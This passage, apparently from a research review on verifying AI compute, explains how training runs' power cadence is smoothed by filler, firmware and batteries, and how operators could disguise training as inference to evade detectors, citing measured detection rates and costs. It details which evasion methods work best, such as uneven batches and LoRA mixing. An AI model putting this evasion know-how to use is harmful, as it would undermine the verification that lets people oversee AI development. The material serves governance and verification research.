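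The filler program uses only numbers held in a chip's registers, its smallest and fastest memory, so it takes up no space in the larger memories that training uses. It also times its own instructions. If they slow down, the training job is probably using the same circuits, and the filler leaves that part of the chip to the training job.

Ardestani and colleagues found that the filler reduced training performance by less than 3%. They report that the pulses from training were "completely mitigated" on a cluster spanning the whole site. *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program, which Oracle chose partly because the company could quickly test it on real training jobs and existing machines.

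The larger cost is electricity. The 100 MW run in the earlier example averages 91 MW because its power drops to 70 MW in each pause. Filling every pause completely raises the average to 100 MW, so the site uses about 10% more energy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 9 MW costs nearly $8 million a year.

### Limits in the chip's firmware

Chip makers can build smoothing into firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. NVIDIA offers three such controls on its GB200 chips: a limit on how fast power may change, a minimum power level, and a delay before power falls when work stops.

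A minimum power level reduces the power swings but may not remove them. If the chips in the example never drop below 90 MW in total, the swing falls from 30 MW to 10 MW and still repeats once a second. A stop delay longer than the pause could remove the dip. Like filler, both controls waste electricity.

Oracle is sceptical of relying on the smoothing features built into newer Nvidia racks, and says these features last only one to two years, depending on use. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data-centre power systems, describes software smoothing as a useful first layer but only a supplement to other measures. A large site may therefore combine software smoothing with energy storage.

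### Batteries and capacitors

Storage can smooth the load without wasting much energy. It charges while the chips pause and discharges while they compute, so the power drawn from the grid stays nearly level. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts storage by whether it sits on the chip, in the rack, at the facility or on the grid. Capacitors close to the chips absorb changes lasting milliseconds, and larger batteries farther away cover minutes or hours.

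Smoothing the cadence takes little energy storage. In the 100 MW example, storage would have to absorb 21 MW for 0.3 seconds and give back 9 MW for 0.7 seconds. That is about 6 megajoules per cycle, or less than 2 kilowatt-hours, for the whole site. The difficulty is moving the energy fast enough, so the power electronics must handle tens of megawatts.

*EasyRider* and the paper by Jensen and colleagues describe the same Stanford prototype, which combines a battery with a passive filter and supplies up to 10 kW to a rack. Its designers set it to limit changes in grid power to 10% of the rack's rated power per second. For a fluctuation of frequency f, the battery system reduces the swing to roughly

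fraction remaining = 1 / √[1 + (f/f_b)²]

where f_b is about 0.016 Hz. At 1 Hz this leaves about 1/63, so a 30 MW swing would shrink to about half a megawatt. The system needs no changes to the training software. In a test with two old graphics chips, it used 19% less energy than filler work, partly because the filler needed a warm-up period.

Constant charging and discharging wears batteries out, but the wear may be slow because each cycle is so shallow. In the prototype, smoothing used less than 1% of the battery's capacity. A model of battery ageing predicted a life of about 60 years on one measured training load and about a decade on another, which had deeper and more frequent swings. Jensen and colleagues still want experiments to check how long the batteries last.

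The parts for the prototype cost about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. Its 10 kW rating covers the rack's entire load, so fitting copies to a whole 100 MW site would take 10,000 units and $35 million in parts. Multiplying the cost per watt by the site's 30 MW swing gives $10.5 million, but that counts only the part of the load that swings.

Neither sum includes assembly, installation, floor space, maintenance or replacement batteries. The prototype also runs on 400-volt direct current, so many existing sites would have to convert their supply. But its battery was deliberately oversized, and mass production should lower the price. Even $35 million is small compared with the cost of the chips. *EasyRider* estimates that the parts cost less than 1.25% of the price of a rack of GB200s. In the example, the electricity wasted by filler would cost more than $35 million over five years.

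### What grid rules require

Grid rules do not yet generally require operators to remove the rhythm from their power draw. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert about data centres and other large computing loads. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), it did so because it had observed sudden load reductions and large oscillations within seconds, which left little or no time to respond.

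NERC addressed the alert to the companies that plan and run the grid, not to data centres. It asked planners to list the data they need from computing loads, including how fast the load can change, as Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains. Recipients had to report on their progress by 3 August, but Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* describes the actions themselves as voluntary. NERC planned to write binding standards by the end of 2026, and these could take effect in 2027 if the federal energy regulator approves them, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

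Most of the rules from 2025 and 2026 that Mughees and colleagues list cover how new sites connect, what data they must supply, and whether they stay connected during a fault. Staying connected became urgent after data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup power almost simultaneously in July 2026, which took about 3.9 gigawatts of demand off the grid. Texas has required large computing loads to ride through such disturbances since 1 August 2026. None of the listed rules is described as a cap on the once-a-second swing.

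According to Jensen and colleagues, the August 2025 draft requirements from Alberta's grid operator would limit how much a data centre's load may change each second, as a share of its contracted capacity.

Even a strict limit of this kind would leave some rhythm in a site's power draw. If a 100 MW site is allowed to change its load by 10 MW a second, its power can fall by 3 MW during a 0.3-second pause and then recover. That swing may be harmless to the grid but still large enough for a verifier to detect.

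### Why the tracker still found filled runs

Kimpson and colleagues tested their cadence tracker on simulated training runs. They filled the pauses in steps, from no added power to the full level of the preceding computing phase. The tracker found every run at every step. This result and Meta's experience rest on different standards and kinds of evidence, which may explain why they seem to conflict.

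Meta's engineers wanted to reduce the swings to a safe size, but the tracker looks for any rhythm stronger than the other fluctuations at the time, however small in megawatts. Some dip may well remain at Meta's site, since the filler draws at most about 800 watts on chips the engineers limited to 1,020 watts.

The site's routine rack measurements are one-second averages logged every few seconds, which is too coarse to show a rhythm near 1 Hz. If Meta's engineers judged the smoothing by readings like these, they could have missed any of the rhythm that remained.

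The tracker's success is harder to explain when the simulated pauses are completely filled, leaving no dip. One possible reason is that the filler copies the model's small random changes in power from one iteration to the next. The load then moves in small steps, each one iteration long, which the tracker could follow. Another possible reason is that the pauses of the site's eight small background jobs stay unfilled, and the tracker may pick up their rhythms. In the model, ordinary inference is noisy enough to hide those rhythms, but a filled training run is much quieter.

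If either explanation is right, the perfect score is weak evidence of how the tracker would perform on real filler. A program that held every chip at one constant level would leave the tracker no steps to follow. If the tracker was picking up the small jobs, it might also raise a false alarm at a site where the same jobs ran while the main cluster was idle.

Only measurements at a smoothed site can settle this, and Kimpson and colleagues had made none by October 2026.

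### Moving the meter

Kimpson and colleagues simulated only equipment that weakens fluctuations in a band around the cadence, not storage that flattens the load. Halving the fluctuations made no difference to the tracker, but removing 90% or more of them at around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz cut its detection rate to between 45% and 63%.

The Stanford system removes over 98% of a 1 Hz swing, but it weakens neighbouring frequencies almost as much, so the rhythm could still stand out from the rest of the load. The half megawatt remaining from a 30 MW swing is about 0.5% of a 100 MW site's power, similar to the random meter error in the simulations. A sensitive meter might still detect the rhythm, because it is concentrated in a few frequencies while random error spreads over all of them. An operator who wanted to hide training could use storage designed to cancel the swing more completely. This would not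 slow training, but the operator would have to buy the equipment and accept wear and some lost energy.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the verifier respond by placing a meter between the storage and the chips, where the load still rises and falls. A meter on the storage itself would also work. To keep the power drawn from the grid steady, the storage has to charge and discharge at the same cadence as the chips' load, so the meter would record that cadence. Adding the storage's output to the power drawn from the grid gives the chips' load, apart from small losses, even if the storage is also charging or discharging for other reasons.

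This is easiest when the storage serves a whole site or a row of racks. Storage inside the racks, as in the Stanford design, would require meters inside the racks too. Mughees and colleagues put Nvidia's latest racks at 190 to 230 kW each, so a 100 MW site would have about 500 racks. The verifier might not need to meter them all, because every rack in a synchronous run follows the same cycle. But an operator who knew which racks had meters could put a hidden run on the others.

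Moving the meter does not help against filler, because filler makes the chip itself draw steady power, and no wire in the building carries the unsmoothed load. A minimum power level set in firmware has the same effect. Storage only alters the power on its way from the grid to the chips, so a meter between the storage and the chips can still measure the original swing. A much faster probe on a chip's supply cable might distinguish filler from training, but it would have to use clues other than the once-a-second rhythm.

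At Meta's site, a single software setting turns the filler on. A verifier could ask an operator to switch such a program off during an inspection, but the power swings would return to the grid, and the operator could pause a hidden run until the inspection ended.

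## What it costs to make training look like inference

Nobody had measured the cost of disguising a training run by 2024, when Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart estimated it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They thought a state hiding a run from another state's inspectors could probably fake most high-level measurements of its chips, such as power draw. Some disguises would slow training only a little. Faking the chips' utilisation, the share of their maximum arithmetic they actually perform, might add about 20% to the cost of training, which Scher and Thiergart thought such a state could afford.

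Three studies from 2026 report detection rates for disguised training, and two of them also measured what the disguises cost. In each study, the researchers tested their own detector on training they had disguised themselves. They mainly disguised it by making the timing irregular, using uneven batches, slowing the chips down, mixing training with inference, and updating only a few weights.

The studies state throughput cost in different units. Gargiulo and Kulp give the share of training speed lost, in tokens per second, while Kimpson and colleagues give the extra time per token. A run at half speed has lost 50% of its speed but takes 100% more time per token. In general, if a run loses a share s of its speed, then

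extra time per token = s / (1 − s)

If the 20% estimate means 20% more time per token, it corresponds to a 17% loss of speed. Neither unit includes the learning cost.

### Disguises that cost speed

Most disguises make the chip spend some of its time on something other than training. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises on 17 language models, using the same H200 chip and supply-cable probe as for ordinary work. They made 680 five-second recordings and reported the loss in training speed for four of the models. Slowing the chip down reduced training speed by about 40%. Mixing training with decoy inference reduced it by 48 to 56%, and splitting up the optimizer update reduced it by 28 to 56%.

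These three disguises did little to hide training. A detector trained only on ordinary work caught every recording with a split update, 80 to 100% of the mixed ones and 74 to 92% of the slowed ones. The ranges are 95% intervals that allow for differences among the 17 models. Gargiulo and Kulp then trained the detector on three of the four disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. When the fourth was one of the three discussed here, the detector caught it at least 99% of the time.

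A facility meter gives the verifier much less detail, but most disguises also failed against it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight disguises in 46 variants. Their cadence tracker, which follows the once-a-second rhythm of training as it drifts, identified training in at least 95% of five-minute windows for 43 of the variants.

Two of the three exceptions used irregular timing, with the chips idle for varying periods between iterations. The more successful one hid 24% of windows and added 159% to the time per token. The other hid only 12%, even though it added 375%. Against tests that look for a fixed frequency, the 159% variant hid 88% of windows, so how well a disguise works depends heavily on the detector.

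The tracker also caught every window when the hidden run used only a fifth of the site's AI power. But smaller training jobs used the rest, and the tracker may have picked up their rhythms, which weakens this evidence. In a separate simulation, other classifiers caught a run that shared the load equally with unrelated work.

Mixing inference with training wastes less computing if the operator has a use for the inference. Gargiulo and Kulp treated the inference as a decoy, so all the time spent on it was wasted. A company that already serves many customers could mix hidden training with inference it had to run anyway, though the training run would still take longer or need more chips.

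### Updating only a few weights

The disguise that worked best against both chip-level detectors combined inference with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. With LoRA, the update fills only about 1% of a five-second recording. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector uses features of the whole recording, which such a brief event hardly changes. The detector caught 30 to 74% of these recordings when trained only on ordinary work, and 48 to 88% after training on the other three disguises.

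Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that searches each recording for the update itself, which shows up as a brief, deep dip in the current, with most of the remaining fluctuation at low frequencies. With this rule, the hardened detector caught at least 98% of the recordings. The update still left a trace, but the disguise had made it too short to affect the detector's averages.

The researchers designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the 98% does not show how well the detector would handle a disguise they had not thought of. They also set the threshold so that the rule caused no additional false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did cause some on recordings they had not used to set the threshold.

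The disguise reduced training speed by 34 to 69% compared with ordinary training of all the weights. LoRA alone is usually much faster than ordinary training, so the slowdown came from the inference. The operator also has less control over what the model learns, because most of the model's weights stay fixed. That may be acceptable for adapting an existing model, but it seriously limits anyone who wants to train a new one. Gargiulo and Kulp leave open whether a disguise could hide training this well and still let all the weights change.

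### When the evader has studied the detector

A verifier can train a detector on known disguises, and an evader can respond with new ones. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises to exploit weaknesses in their current telemetry detector, then retrained the detector on the results. They ended up with 20 families of disguise and 421 disguised runs.

The original detector missed every run from one family of disguises and caught only 6% and 11% of runs from two others. Rahman and Tajdari then tested a hardened detector on each of the 20 families after leaving that family out of its training. It caught 80%, 94% and 59% of runs from the same three families and averaged 92% across all 20, though five were still below 90%. Once the detector had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every run that used it, but a verifier facing a new disguise would have no examples.

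Four of the families spread disguised training over several chips, and the detector caught at least 99.6% of each. Chips that train together have to exchange data, which leaves extra traces in the telemetry. This is encouraging for the verifier, since a frontier run needs thousands of chips. But Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips, all in one machine, and larger clusters use different connections between machines.

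Some disguises that changed the chip's readings were detectable in the machine's total power use. Four families kept the computer's main processor so busy that the machine drew 180 to 230 watts more than the graphics chip reported, compared with 68 to 80 watts more during ordinary AI and scientific work. A meter at the wall records this extra power, so an evader monitored by both the meter and the chip's telemetry would have to disguise both readings at the same time.

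In the last round, the evader could examine the detector and adapt to its decisions. The best of these disguises escaped the previous round's detector 94% of the time. After training on other disguises of this kind, the detector caught 87% of the disguised training that updated all the weights and 43% of the disguised training that used LoRA.

Rahman and Tajdari call evasion by someone who has the detector a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. A forum reply, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, argues that this would be the normal case between states, because two governments that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the detector, so the evader would have it from the start. The reply suggests publishing the method but keeping secret when the verifier takes measurements and which ones it uses.

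This objection is convincing for a treaty, but less so when a cloud company monitors its customers, because the company can keep its detector private. Kimpson and colleagues already assume that the operator knows their detector and its threshold.

An AI operator that has the detector can also test a disguise on its own chips, see whether it works and try again before the verifier takes any readings. Someone planning a nuclear test can hardly do this, because a trial explosion might be detected.

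### Why uneven batches hide training

In the remaining exception to the tracker's success, the operator varies how much data the chips process in each iteration. Iterations then differ in length, which makes the rhythm less regular. This did not slow training at all, because the chips are never idle.

Moderate variation made almost no difference, and the tracker still caught at least 95% of windows. The strongest variation that Kimpson and colleagues tested hid 55% of them. A second version, which kept the average batch at its usual size, hid 73%.

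A better detector recovers only part of this loss. Kimpson and colleagues also tried a statistic that adds up the evidence from every path the rhythm could have taken, instead of scoring only the best path. In new simulations, it raised detection from 45% to 61% for the first version and from 28% to 36% for the second.

### Why uneven batches slow learning

The operator pays for uneven batches in learning. The gradient from a batch is only an estimate of the gradient over all the training data. A larger batch gives a better estimate, but each further example improves it by less. Kimpson and colleagues describe this with a formula that McCandlish and other researchers published in 2018:

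h(B) = B / (B + B_noise)

Here B is the batch size, and h is the progress the model makes in one update, as a fraction of what it would make with a perfect gradient. B_noise is the gradient noise scale, the batch size at which h is 50%. At four times that batch size, h is 80%, so the operator uses four times the data per update for only 1.6 times the progress.

Uneven batches are therefore inefficient even if their average size stays the same. Suppose every batch normally has size B_noise, so h is 0.50. If the operator alternates between batches of 0.2 and 1.8 times that size, h alternates between 0.17 and 0.64, which averages 0.40. The run then needs about 24% more data to make the same progress, because the large batches waste more data than the small ones save.

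The general formula also allows for a change in the average batch size:

extra data = [h(B₀) / B₀] / [mean of h(B) / mean of B] − 1

B₀ is the ordinary batch size, and the means are over the uneven batches. Both fractions measure progress per unit of data.

Kimpson and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, with 30 million weights, on 400 million tokens. With the first version of uneven batches, the model finished at a loss that an ordinary run reached after about 109 million tokens. The disguised run therefore needed 267% more data and compute to reach the same loss. Its largest batches were so big that the model got only about a third as many updates from the same amount of text.

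The second version kept the usual number of updates and had a 93% overhead over ordinary training. Kimpson and colleagues then tuned the training settings separately for the ordinary and disguised runs, which reduced the overhead only to 81%.

These overheads may not hold for a frontier model. The formula had predicted 163% for the first version, well below the measured 267%. Its prediction also depends on the gradient noise scale, B_noise. The predicted overhead is 184% if B_noise equals the ordinary batch size, but only 53% if B_noise is 16 times as large. An operator whose ordinary batches are small compared with the noise scale would therefore have a lower overhead. But developers with thousands of chips have a reason to use large batches, which keep every chip busy, and this would raise the overhead. Only experiments on larger models can show which effect is larger.

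### Adding up a day of evidence

A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so a disguise has to work many times in a row. If the tracker had an independent 27% chance of detecting the second version in each five-minute window, it would detect 98% of runs within an hour.

This calculation is too optimistic for two reasons. More windows mean more false alarms, so the verifier needs stronger evidence before accusing anyone. The windows of one run also resemble each other, because a run whose cadence is easy to hide in one window is easy to hide in the others.

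Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows in a way that limits false alarms over the whole period. They first compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows of ordinary inference. The share of these that score at least as high gives a p-value, p, which they turn into a factor:

e = 1 / (2√p)

A window with a p-value of 0.01 gets a factor of 5. A p-value of 0.25 gets a factor of 1, and higher p-values get factors below 1. The verifier multiplies the factors together as the windows come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five windows in a row with a p-value of 0.01 would be enough, since 5⁵ is 3,125.

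At an innocent site the factors average 1, so the chance that their product ever passes 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days of innocent work, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit. The limit assumes that innocent windows are independent. This assumption could fail at a real site, for example if a machine with a regular cycle ran in the background for weeks.

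| Time watched | First version caught | Second version caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | not needed | 87% |

The figures are for 200 simulated runs of each version. In nearly all the runs that went undetected for a day, the evidence was not building up on average, so this test would probably not detect them in a month either.

The 87% detection rate may also be too high for a determined evader. Kimpson and colleagues chose each run's cadence at random, and the disguise worked well only at some cadences. An operator who knows the detector could choose one of those cadences, and more than 13% of such runs might then escape detection.

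### The prices side by side

The table lists the disguises whose overhead has been measured and gives each loss of throughput in both units. Gargiulo and Kulp's detection rate is for five-second recordings and a detector that had not been trained on the disguise. Kimpson and colleagues' rate is for single five-minute windows.

| Disguise | Study | Caught | Speed lost | Extra time per token | Extra data for the same loss |
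|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the update | Gargiulo and Kulp | 100% | 28–56% | 39–126% | not measured |
| Slowing down | Gargiulo and Kulp | 100% | 39–42% | 64–72% | not measured |
| Mixing with inference | Gargiulo and Kulp | 99–100% | 48–56% | 93–128% | not measured |
| Mixing, and updating few weights | Gargiulo and Kulp | 48–88%; at least 98% with the added rule | 34–69% | 51–226% | not measured |
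| Irregular timing, best variant | Kimpson and colleagues | 76% | 61% | 159% | not measured |
| Uneven batches, first version | Kimpson and colleagues | 45% | about 0% | about 0% | 267% |
| Uneven batches, second version | Kimpson and colleagues | 27% | 0% expected | 0% expected | 93%; 81% after tuning |

The chip-level disguise that slowed training least still added 39% to the time per token, nearly twice the 20% overhead that Scher and Thiergart suggested, and it did not hide the training. Uneven batches did not slow the chips, but they made learning less efficient, and even after tuning that penalty was about four times the 20% estimate.

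The chip-level slowdowns were measured on models with 4 to 21 billion weights, and they may shrink as models grow. Splitting up the update reduced training speed by 56% for the smallest of the four models and 28% for the largest. Mixing inference with LoRA reduced it by 69% and 34%. With only four models, this trend could be a coincidence, and the largest model also has a different design, in which only part of the model works on each token.

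Kimpson and colleagues tested each disguise separately, but combining them could slow training less or be harder to detect. At the chip level, the hardest disguise to detect was a combination of two, although Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught at least 97% of their own combined disguises when it had not trained on them. The slowdown figures also leave out energy storage, which requires extra equipment instead of slowing training.

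Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the costs of mixing and idle time are "unviable at frontier scale". They did not measure prices, so this is a judgement about what developers would accept.

### Whether a state would pay

With a 93% learning cost, a training run that needed $100 million of computing would need $193 million. That could deter a company that competes on cost, but a government that wanted the model for military reasons might consider it cheap. According to the forum reply, evaders who do not care about profit "can pay and they can wait", so a performance penalty would probably not stop them. The reply proposes relying instead on tracking where chips are and being able to switch them off.

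Besides costing money, disguising a training run as inference slows it down. An evader with a fixed number of chips would need almost twice as long to finish the run, and a rival who trained openly could get ahead in that time. Using twice as many chips would avoid the delay, but that would be difficult if an agreement also limited or counted chips. A longer run also gives the verifier more time to find other evidence, even if the power readings don't reveal the training.

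The verifier can also make disguise harder by learning what permitted work looks like at the site. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors get temporary access to the code, watch the operator run its most common approved workloads, and record power and network activity. Later readings would have to match these recordings, and a clear departure would lead to another inspection. To disguise training, the operator would then have to imitate particular known workloads, which is harder than just making it not look like training.

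No one has yet tested how much this would add to the evader's costs. The operator would have to show inspectors code it may want to keep secret, and do so again after every major software change. The inspectors might also struggle to confirm that the chips were running the code they had been shown.

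## Total energy and heat as limits on hidden computation

Most disguises change when a chip works or what else it does, but every operation still uses energy. A verifier who cannot recognise training might instead add up the electricity used and calculate the most computing it could have powered. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, from the cadence tracker team, measures how tight that limit is on a real chip.

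### Why one reading fits many workloads

The paper models a chip's power draw as

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy each one costs. P₀ is the overhead, the power that goes on things other than arithmetic, such as leakage current and cooling.

Suppose a chip draws 300 watts, of which 100 watts is overhead. If each operation uses 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), the other 200 watts can power 100 trillion operations a second. If each uses 1 picojoule, they can power 200 trillion. The meter reads 300 watts in both cases. A more accurate meter would not help, because the verifier sees only the total power, while the operator controls the number of operations per second, the energy each one uses and part of the overhead. Seismologists have a similar problem when estimating yield, since a weak signal can come from a small explosion or from a larger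 one in a cavity.

The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the values being processed, where the numbers are stored, and the chip's voltage. Developers usually train large models with 16-bit numbers, but chips can also work with 32-bit numbers or 8-bit integers, and wider numbers take more energy because they need more circuitry. Multiplying zeros takes little energy because transistors use energy when they switch, and few of them switch. Fetching a number takes more energy the further it is stored from the arithmetic circuits. The energy per operation also rises with the square of the voltage.

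To measure these effects, the researchers had an Nvidia A100 multiply large matrices in 60 combinations of format, values and storage location.

| What the operator changes | Effect on energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5-fold |
| Values being multiplied | 1.88-fold |
| Where the numbers are stored | 1.04-fold |
| Voltage | about 1.5-fold (estimated) |

Energy use per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules for the combination that multiplied 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules, about 25 times more, for one that used 32-bit numbers. Where the numbers were stored made little difference because this task does a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches. The researchers expect a larger effect in work that relies more on memory. They could not measure the effect of voltage because the computing centre did not let them set the chip's clock speed.

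### The most that could stay hidden

Suppose the operator declares some work and the verifier can confirm that it ran in the declared number format. The verifier cannot do this with a power meter and needs some other method. The verifier can then use these measurements to set a limit on how much undeclared work also ran.

The verifier does not know exactly what the declared work should have cost. To avoid accusing an honest operator, it can raise an alarm only if the total energy exceeds the highest plausible cost of that work plus the highest plausible overhead. A dishonest operator can run the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep the overhead low and spend the difference on hidden work:

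hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation.

It helps to measure work in "machines". One machine is the number of operations the chip could do in the whole period at its published top speed in the declared format. If the declared work uses a share h of that capacity, the energy limit becomes

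energy limit = sh + b

where s is (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden, and b is the spare overhead energy divided by the energy that one machine of hidden work would need.

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If the chip runs hidden work γ times as fast as declared work, then

capacity limit = γ(1 − h)

The most that could stay hidden is the smaller of the two limits. The energy limit rises with h, because more declared work provides more cover, while the capacity limit falls. The worst case for the verifier is where they meet:

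worst case = γ(s + b) / (s + γ)

The A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation for declared work in 16-bit numbers. To find how much energy hidden work uses, the researchers ran a fixed amount of declared work in each 10-second period, added varying amounts of hidden work and measured the increase in energy use. Of the hidden operations, multiplications of 8-bit zeros added the least energy, at 0.53 picojoules each. The researchers used the lower end of the statistical uncertainty, 0.51 picojoules, to avoid understating how much work an operator could hide.

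The overhead varied from 62.9 watts on a cold chip to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. With a 5% allowance for measurement error at each end, this leaves the operator 41.2 watts to exploit. The A100's published top speed is 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. Therefore:

- s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14
- b = 41.2 watts / (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) = 0.26
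- γ = 624 / 312 = 2

The worst case is 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2), or 1.16 machines. It occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity.

| Capacity used by declared work | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Most that could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The result can exceed one machine because 8-bit work runs twice as fast as the declared 16-bit work. The researchers think an operator secretly training a frontier model would more likely use 16-bit numbers, which would reduce the worst case to 0.66.

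Above 42%, the capacity limit is lower than the limit from the power meter, so the meter adds nothing to what the verifier could calculate from the declaration and the chip's published speed. A power meter therefore helps most with chips that are supposed to be lightly used.

### How much the researchers actually hid

The figure of 1.16 assumes that the operator can minimise every source of energy use at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. The researchers therefore also tried to hide work from the energy test. In an honest run, the A100 did a fixed amount of declared work with values that take a lot of energy to process, then sat idle until 10 seconds had passed. In a dishonest run, it did the same declared work with values that take less energy and used some of the remaining time for hidden 8-bit work.

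The two runs used nearly the same energy. When the declared work took up 10% of the chip's capacity, they averaged 1,291 and 1,279 joules, and the dishonest run hid 0.19 machines of work. At 21.6%, it hid 0.41 machines and only just passed the test. The formula's limit at that level is 0.72 machines, so the run hid a little over half of that limit. At the speeds the programs reached, the declared and hidden work would not have fitted into 10 seconds if the declared work had used more than about 24% of capacity.

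Therefore, at least 0.41 and at most 1.16 machines' worth of computation can stay hidden. But the hidden operations in this test used only 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. The same researchers measured parts of a real language model at 2.5 to 3.2 picojoules per operation. At 2.5 picojoules, the energy used for 0.41 machines' worth of hidden operations would run only about 0.09 machines' worth. The experiment shows that energy is a poor measure of the number of operations, but it does not show that an operator could hide 0.41 machines' worth of useful training.

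### Checks that lower the limit

A verifier who knows more than the total energy can lower the limit on hidden computation. Each row of the table adds one condition to those above it.

| Added check or assumption | Most that could stay hidden |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 machines |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work to measure its energy cost | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the measured language-model work | 0.071 |
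| The overhead is that of a chip already at work | 0.059 |

By re-running the declared work, the verifier learns which values it used and how much energy they took, so the operator can no longer exploit the difference between high-energy and low-energy values. The figure of 0.34 assumes that the verifier's chips match the operator's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. Separate A100s agreed to within 2 to 3%, which is close enough, but a gap of 0.2 picojoules, which is possible between chips from different makers, would raise the limit to about 0.54.

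The verifier also has to know the clock speed the operator used for the work, because chips usually change voltage and clock speed together. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about one machine even after the re-run. The researchers suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick it up, but no method is ready for use.

The largest proportional drop, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from an assumption about the operator rather than a measurement at the site. The researchers took one layer of a trained language model, converted it to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text in two configurations. The more efficient one used about five times as much energy per operation as multiplying zeros. An operator gains nothing by secretly multiplying zeros, so it is reasonable to assume that hidden work uses more energy than that. But testing two configurations does not establish the minimum energy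 needed for useful work, and an operator who found a way to train with less energy per operation could hide more computation.

The final step assumes that declared or hidden work keeps the chip busy throughout, so its overhead never falls to the low level of a cold chip. This narrows the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Most of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead, and a trusted direct measurement of overhead could halve that figure to 0.030.

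All these figures come from A100 chips, and the researchers read the energy from the chip's own counter. A separate meter would also record power supply losses and the energy used for cooling, which would add uncertainty. The researchers have not worked out a limit on hidden computation for a whole data centre, where an operator could also choose how to divide declared and hidden work among the chips.

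A small share can still be a lot of computing at a large site. If the limit of 0.059 applied to each of 10,000 A100s, about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations could stay hidden in 90 days. That is well below the former US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but above the 10²⁴ at which one treaty proposal listed in *How to Catch a GPU* would prohibit training. At 1.16 machines per chip, the total would be 2.8 × 10²⁵.

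### Three times the energy per token

Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as running inference on it, because training adds a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training also needs three times the energy, and that an operator can shift this energy use around or train less, but cannot avoid it.

Training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference if both jobs use the same model, the same number format and similar hardware. But a power meter does not count tokens, so an operator could train on 1 million tokens and claim to have run inference on 3 million, which would use about as much energy.

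The number format can also outweigh the factor of three. In the A100 measurements, an operation used up to 19.5 picojoules with 32-bit numbers and up to 2.19 picojoules with 16-bit numbers. At those rates, inference with 32-bit numbers would use about three times as much energy per token as training with 16-bit numbers.

The threefold difference is more useful to a verifier who has a trustworthy count of the tokens and can re-run some of the inference to measure how much energy it uses. The verifier can then treat the inference as declared work in the calculation of hidden work and check how much energy is left over. Getting such a count from an operator who may be lying is a separate problem.

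Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more important as evaders learn to disguise other features of training. However, their own classifier uses power levels only in its first stage, which decides whether a job is machine learning at all. The second stage uses patterns over time to separate training from inference. They left power levels out of that stage partly so that an operator could not fool it by imitating the levels of a different chip.

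They tested another measure that ignores timing, the amount of arithmetic a chip does per byte it moves to or from memory. Of 286 inference and other non-training configurations on an H100, 101 fell within the range for training. Processing a long prompt, for instance, came very close to training on this measure.

### Heat as a second measure of energy

Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses ends up as heat. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and has to get rid of about the same amount of heat. An operator therefore cannot reduce the total heat without using less energy.

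At a water-cooled site, a verifier with access to the pipes could calculate the heat from the cooling water:

heat per second = water flow × heat capacity of water × rise in temperature

If the cooling water warms by 10 °C, removing 10 megawatts of heat takes about 240 litres a second. Measuring the water's flow and temperature rise could reveal electricity that bypassed the power meter, for example from a generator on the site. But the amount of computing would remain as uncertain as it is with a power meter, since many operations that each use little energy can give off as much heat as a few that use more.

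Heat is also a worse guide to timing than power, because the chips, the coolant and the building take time to warm up and cool down. This lag weakens a fast rhythm in the same way as the Stanford battery system does. If the temperature at the sensor takes 10 seconds to make about two-thirds of its adjustment to a new load, a 1 Hz rhythm keeps 1.6% of its swing, compared with 0.05% if the adjustment takes 5 minutes.

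Changes over hours would still be visible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that infrared satellites could find working data centres, whose temperature may stay within a narrow range all day. However, many smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. A steady temperature at a data centre might come from a long training run or from inference on a large batch of stored text.

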